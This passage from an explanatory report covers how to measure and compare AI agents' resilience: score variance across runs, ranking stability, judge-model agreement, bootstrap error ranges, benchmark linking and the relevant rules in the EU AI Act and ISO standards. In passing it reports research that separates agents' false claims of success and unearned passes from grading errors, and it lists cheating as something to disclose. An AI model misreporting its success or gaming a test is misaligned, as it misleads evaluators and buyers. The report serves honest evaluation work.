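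Scores can vary much more when the tester's method changes between runs. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) reports 23 runs of one unchanged set-up on LiveMCPBench, a test of tool use, with scores from 57.9 to 76.8 per cent. A language model rewrote the marking criteria for every run and another model judged the results, so the spread reflects changes in the agent's behaviour, the criteria and the judging.

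Scores can change without much effect on the ranking. In *Accelerate Bench* (2026), eight agents each did the same programming tasks in three rounds. The same agents came first, second and last every time, although the leader's score ranged from 32.7 to 40.2 per cent. Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one reverses the other, was between 0.79 and 0.86, so only two or three of the 28 pairs of agents changed order between rounds.

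A ranking of systems can stay mostly the same when the tasks change. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) compared rankings on public and held-out tasks and found a tau of 0.88, which means about 94 per cent of pairs of systems kept the same order. A buyer can probably rely on large gaps between systems in a well-run test, but not on the order of close competitors.

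A stable total can also hide unstable results on individual tasks. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) ran each of five agent set-ups five times on 108 professional tasks. Depending on the agent, between 18 and 46 per cent of tasks changed band (pass, partial or fail) between runs. The researchers report instability separately from wrong grading, unearned passes and false claims of success, because an average would hide which problem an agent has. Of 84 recorded passes, 19 cleared all four checks.

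Evidence is mixed on how well judge models agree with one another. In *OmniaBench* (2026), all five judge models agreed on 86.3 per cent of individual pass-or-fail decisions, but agreement was only moderate after allowing for chance. *EnterpriseClawBench* (2026) found that capable judges kept strong systems near the top of the ranking and weak ones near the bottom, but the middle was less stable. Less capable judges gave higher scores, so the paper advises against mixing different judges' scores in one leaderboard.

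### An error range for a composite

A composite score needs its own error range, and so does the difference between two systems' scores, because the ranges for the parts don't show how their errors combine. Some of the error comes from variation between runs of the same system. *AgentLens* (2026), which rates coding agents on a composite quality index, reports that five runs of one model had a mean score of 67.28 out of 100 and a standard deviation of 0.94. Changes in whether the agent's work passed formal checks accounted for 60.5 per cent of the variance, and half of the 32 scenarios passed in some runs and failed in others.

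If two agents' scores each had a standard deviation of 0.94, a lead of less than about 2.6 points after one run each could easily be due to chance. With five runs each, that threshold would fall to about 1.2 points. The leading household robot's margin of 0.018, or 1.8 points on this scale, would therefore be convincing after five runs each but not after one. This calculation accounts for variation between runs but not for the choice of tasks.

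A method called the bootstrap can include the choice of tasks by repeatedly drawing new samples from the existing results. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) uses a version that keeps all the attempts at one task together. A tester could apply it to a composite as follows:

1. Run every system several times on the same tasks, with and without each disturbance, and repeat the judging each time.
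2. Draw a random sample of tasks, allowing the same task to appear more than once, and keep all the systems' results for each task together.
3. Recalculate the parts, the composite scores and the difference between the systems.
4. Repeat the second and third steps 2,000 times, then report the range that contains the middle 95 per cent of differences and how often each system came first.

A task's results need to stay together because a difficult task may lower both resistance and recovery, and may lower every system's score. Treating these results as independent would give the wrong range. If the score is meant to apply to new kinds of disturbance, the sampling has to include disturbances as well as tasks. With only three kinds of disturbance in the test, the range would be very rough.

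The tester must also decide in advance which failed runs to exclude. Sediqin and colleagues exclude runs that fail because of the infrastructure, such as when the sandbox (the isolated computer environment where an agent works) stops working. That makes sense when measuring an agent's consistency, but in a resilience test, a sandbox failure might be one of the disturbances, and excluding those runs would remove the result that the buyer wanted.

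### Two ways to get a common scale

Ecologists have tried to make resilience comparable across ecosystems. Johannes Ingrisch and Michael Bahn objected that many studies used metrics that were hardly comparable, according to the University of Innsbruck's *A common currency for resilience*. In *Towards a Comparable Quantification of Resilience* (2018), they propose dividing both the impact of a disturbance and the recovery rate by the system's undisturbed level, then plotting the two together.

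For the invented systems, the method gives these coordinates:

| System | Impact as a share of baseline | Recovery per time unit as a share of baseline |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.111 | 0 |
| B | 0.444 | 0.044 |
| C | 0.222 | 0.028 |

Dividing impact by the recovery rate gives the time to return to baseline, which is 10 time units for B and 8 for C. B recovers faster but takes longer because its impact was larger. The plot shows both facts, whereas either measure alone would show only one.

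Using this method for AI would require an undisturbed copy of each system, the same disturbance for all systems and a shared unit of time. A recovery rate per mini-batch can't be plotted on the same axis as one per hour. The tester would also need a rule for recoveries like D's, which are fast at first and slow later. The method has no axis for adaptation, and like other ratios it favours systems with a low baseline. It gives each system two coordinates, so ranking the systems would still require weights.

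Another approach is to use systems that have taken more than one test to link the tests. Epoch AI, a research organisation, does this for general ability with its Capabilities Index, which puts models tested on different benchmarks on one scale. A common statistical model for this purpose is:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^[−a × (ability − difficulty)])

Each system has an ability, and each test has a difficulty and a slope, which determines how sharply the score rises with ability. Suppose P scores 0.73 on test 1, and Q scores 0.50 on test 2. A third system scores 0.50 on test 1 but only 0.27 on test 2, so test 2 appears harder. If both slopes are 1, test 2 is 1 unit more difficult, and P and Q have the same ability despite their different scores.

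The result depends on test 2 being harder for P and Q by the same amount. If test 1 contains failed tools and test 2 contains attacks, the third system's scores might differ because it has good retry software and weak defences. Using several linking systems of different kinds would reduce that risk.

Hardy and colleagues used a related method to pool nine agent benchmarks, linking them through shared models and scaffolds. They checked the estimated model abilities against four other benchmarks and found an average Kendall's tau of 0.789, compared with 0.463 for a simple average of benchmark scores. This is encouraging, but three of the four comparisons included only six or seven models. The method can't properly compare groups of systems with no connections between them, and even a sophisticated statistical model can't make up for the missing tests.

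To build a resilience version, different testers would have to run some of the same systems, with the same harness and update rules. They should start with separate scales for resistance, recovery and adaptation. A single scale would treat all three as measures of one ability, and the weak correlations in Princeton's reliability figures give little reason to think they are.

### What laws and standards ask for

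Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to have appropriate levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. These systems must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, and developers can use backups and fail-safe plans to make them robust. If a system keeps learning in use, its developers must address the risk that biased outputs will affect later inputs. The article also calls for measures against attacks, including poisoned training data and inputs designed to cause mistakes.

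These duties concern resistance, recovery and harmful adaptation, but the article doesn't require a resilience score. It does require developers to declare accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. As *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* points out, the Act doesn't give a detailed method for assessing robustness or resilience.

The duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet. An amending law postponed them, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, such as machinery.

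The second part of ISO/IEC 24029, a series on the robustness of neural networks, covers formal methods, which check mathematically whether a property holds for a whole range of inputs instead of only the tested ones. *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* reports that this part defines properties such as stability and sensitivity but lacks performance metrics for them, and mainly suits tasks such as classification. For the power-grid agent, the researchers had to supply their own measures. They tested the stability property partly by counting how often false readings changed the agent's decision, and the reachability property by counting the steps before the grid failed. Both counts measure resistance, so a composite would need other methods for recovery and adaptation.

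A Virginia Tech framework, *Framework for Artificial Intelligence (AI) Resilience Through Evaluation of Systems and Technology* (2025), or FAIREST, comes closer to covering resilience as a whole. It helps testers plan how to assess AI-enabled systems, including under cyberattack. It classifies disturbances and provides nine elements for working out testable requirements, spread over three phases: resilience planning, resilient response and human-AI teaming. The researchers demonstrated it on a simulation in which several agents cross a minefield in reduced visibility.

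FAIREST could help testers match disturbances and decide how people fit into the system boundary. But it is a planning method that leaves target and threshold values to future work, so two teams could follow the same plan and set different pass marks. FAIREST, Article 15 and ISO/IEC 24029 do not call for a single resilience score.

### What to publish with a score

A published score should come with enough information for a buyer to check the six conditions and judge the uncertainty. If two tests differ in only some conditions, the buyer may still be able to compare one part of the score. For example, the agent's resistance can be compared with the hosted model's before either has changed, even if their later update rules differ. The table shows the minimum information to publish, with invented details for the email agent.

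| Information | Example |
|---|---|
| System and boundary | Model version, harness and saved notes from 1 June; staff corrections count as part of the system |
| Disturbances | A new order format in 30 per cent of messages, lasting for the whole test |
| Window and clock | 12 weeks of clock time, starting when the new format arrives |
| Baseline | 90 per cent correct, from a parallel run with the old format |
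| Updates and help | The agent may add notes, the developer may not change the model, and staff log every correction |
| Part results | 75 per cent correct just after the change and 85 per cent after a week, with no full recovery |
| Composite and formula | 0.94, the average share of baseline performance over 12 weeks, with no extra points for recovery or adaptation |
| Evidence and uncertainty | Number of messages and runs, method of judging, excluded runs, any cheating, and a 95 per cent range for the score |
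| Validity | Retest after any change to the model, harness or email software |
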